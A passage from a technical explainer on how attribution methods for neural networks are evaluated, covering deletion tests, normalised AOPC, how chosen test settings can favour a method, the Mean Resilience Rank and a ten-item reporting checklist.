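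Duan and colleagues expect a more varied set of test cases to even out missingness bias. Adding networks and datasets can even out errors that differ between them. But if one replacement value gives the same methods an advantage every time, removing that advantage also requires varying the replacement value between cases.

Counting wins also ignores their size. Of two baselines, one that wins 14 cases by 0.001 and loses 12 by 0.1 would rank first under Meta-Rank but second under LATEC's procedure. Reporting both results takes almost no extra computation and reveals such disagreements.

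### Scores from different networks

Raw deletion scores are hard to compare between networks because the best and worst possible scores differ, partly due to the number of classes. Klein and colleagues note that when a test has ruined an image, a classifier with two classes still gives each a probability of about 0.5. With 1,000 classes, the probability of the original class can fall almost to zero. The area under the deletion curve is therefore larger for two classes, however good the attributions are.

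*Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows the problem for language models that classify short texts. AOPC, the "area over the perturbation curve", is the average drop in the output as a test removes more and more features. The lowest and highest scores that any order of removal could achieve varied significantly between models. The remedy is to rescale each score to that range:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

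In a toy example, each of two networks has an output of 10, and removing a feature lowers the output by exactly that feature's contribution. The same AOPC then means different things:

| Contributions of four features | Order tested | AOPC | Lowest | Highest | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 7 | 5 | 7.5 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 7, 1, 1 | 7 | 4 | 8.5 | 0.67 |

The raw scores don't show that the ranking errors are more serious on the second network. On the first, the ranking only swaps features with similar contributions, but on the second it places an almost useless feature above the most important one.

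Finding the limits is hard because even ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. For longer inputs, a beam search can estimate the limits by keeping only the most promising partial orders at each step.

In the experiments, normalising changed the ranking of the models substantially but mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within each model. The same should hold for baselines, since the rescaling for a single input doesn't depend on which baseline produced the order. Researchers can therefore use raw scores to compare baselines on one network, but they need to normalise the scores or use ranks when averaging over several networks, because otherwise the networks with the widest ranges count most. SRG subtracts one deletion curve from another, which removes the effect of a random order but doesn't give every network the same range.

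Normalising does not change the replacement value's influence. The lowest and highest scores come from the same altered inputs as the score itself, so any unnatural response the model has to those inputs affects them too.

### Picking settings that favour a method

With so many settings to choose from, an evaluator can pick the ones that make a favourite method win. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) did this in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* to show how easy it is. They varied three settings of a deletion test within limits common in the literature: the number of pixels removed at each step, what replaced them (Gaussian noise, uniform noise or blur), and whether the attributions were normalised. These choices give 18 versions of the test.

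On handwritten digits, switching from uniform noise to blur was enough to move LRP from last place to first. For a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, they could make each of three methods win. Lower scores are better:

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
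| Plain gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

On ImageNet, there was less room for manipulation, and the plain gradient had the best score whichever method the settings were meant to favour.

Wickstrøm and colleagues also tuned the settings for one method at a time and lowered LRP's score on the digits from 25.20 to 7.86. This drop may reflect fewer steps in the test, because the score appears to grow with the number of steps. In two of their comparisons on the digits, the scores of all three methods roughly doubled or halved together, as they would if the number of steps had doubled or halved. Changes in the order of the methods, as in the table above, are much stronger evidence of manipulation.

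The same trick would work for baselines. An evaluator could favor a blurred baseline by deleting pixels with a blur, or a black baseline by painting them black. Trying many versions of a test would also often produce a favorable result by chance. If six baselines were equally good and 18 versions of a test ranked them independently at random, a given baseline would come first in at least one version 96% of the time. Real versions of a test are related, so the figure would be lower, but an evaluator who reports only one of them can still mislead people without fabricating anything. Evaluators can also do this by accident if they stop adjusting a test as soon as the result looks reasonable.

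As a defence, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks the methods under every combination of settings and averages the results:

$$r_m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{R_m(a)}{M}$$

A is the set of allowed settings, M is the number of methods, and R is a method's rank under setting a, counted from 0. With three methods, the possible values for one setting are 0, 0.33 and 0.67. Across all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29 (standard deviation 0.14), KernelSHAP 0.31 (0.31) and the plain gradient 0.41 (0.30). Given these standard deviations, the gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is weak evidence of a real difference.

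This defence multiplies the computation needed for the tests by the number of settings, though the evaluator can reuse the maps. The choice of the set A can still bias the result. Two of the three replacement values in this experiment were noise, so the average favours methods that do well with noise. Wickstrøm and colleagues accept that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier. An evaluator can largely prevent this by publishing the set before computing any scores, and then publishing the score for every setting as well as the average. Readers can then check whether a baseline scores best only when the replacement value matches it.

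### A reporting checklist

Publishing the settings also allows other people to repeat a comparison. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten things that any study using attributions should report. The right-hand column shows what a study of the goldfinch photograph with expected gradients might write:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. The model, its training and the output explained | Inception V4, trained on ImageNet; the goldfinch logit |
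| 2. What counts as a feature, and how the map displays the scores | Pixels; sum of the three colour scores, absolute value, cap at the 99th percentile |
| 3. The baseline or distribution of baselines | 500 random images from ImageNet's training set |
| 4. What it means for a feature to be absent | The pixel takes its value from a training image |
| 5. The path or sampling design | Straight lines, with one random point for each baseline |
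| 6. Which axioms the method satisfies and which it doesn't | Exact scores satisfy completeness relative to the average output over the baselines; a finite sample only approximates it |
| 7. The amount of computation, random seeds and uncertainty | 500 gradients; the spread over five runs with different seeds |
| 8. The result of a sanity check | How the map changes when the network's weights are random |
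| 9. A measure of faithfulness or stability | Deletion score, compared with a random order |
| 10. Known ways the method can fail in this setting | Positive and negative scores from different baselines can cancel |

Published studies often leave out part of the third item. For example, LATEC's table of settings gives the number of samples for expected gradients but not which examples they came from. Since the colour that "zero" stands for depends on the encoding, a study should name the colour as well as the number.

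Zero is usually an average colour on ImageNet, which Sarpong and Commey overlook when they write that a zero baseline is almost always wrong for images and recommend a blurred or average image instead. Their advice is also hard to reconcile with their more careful position that researchers use different baselines to answer different questions. In that view, dependence on the baseline is a fault only if researchers don't state which baseline they used, or if they present one result as the only correct one.

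When two methods seem to disagree, one suggestion is to check the reported items in order. The first check is whether both methods explain the same output and use the same features. The second is whether they use the same baseline and the same definition of an absent feature. The third is approximation error, which a run with more samples can reveal. The methods really disagree only if all of these match.

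The checklist includes the metric but has no separate entry for the replacement value, and a comparison of baselines needs one. The choice of replacement value can reverse a study's ranking, so reporting only "deletion score, 0.18" is not enough. The study should state the replacement value as precisely as the baseline, along with the number of pixels removed at each step and the point at which the test stops.
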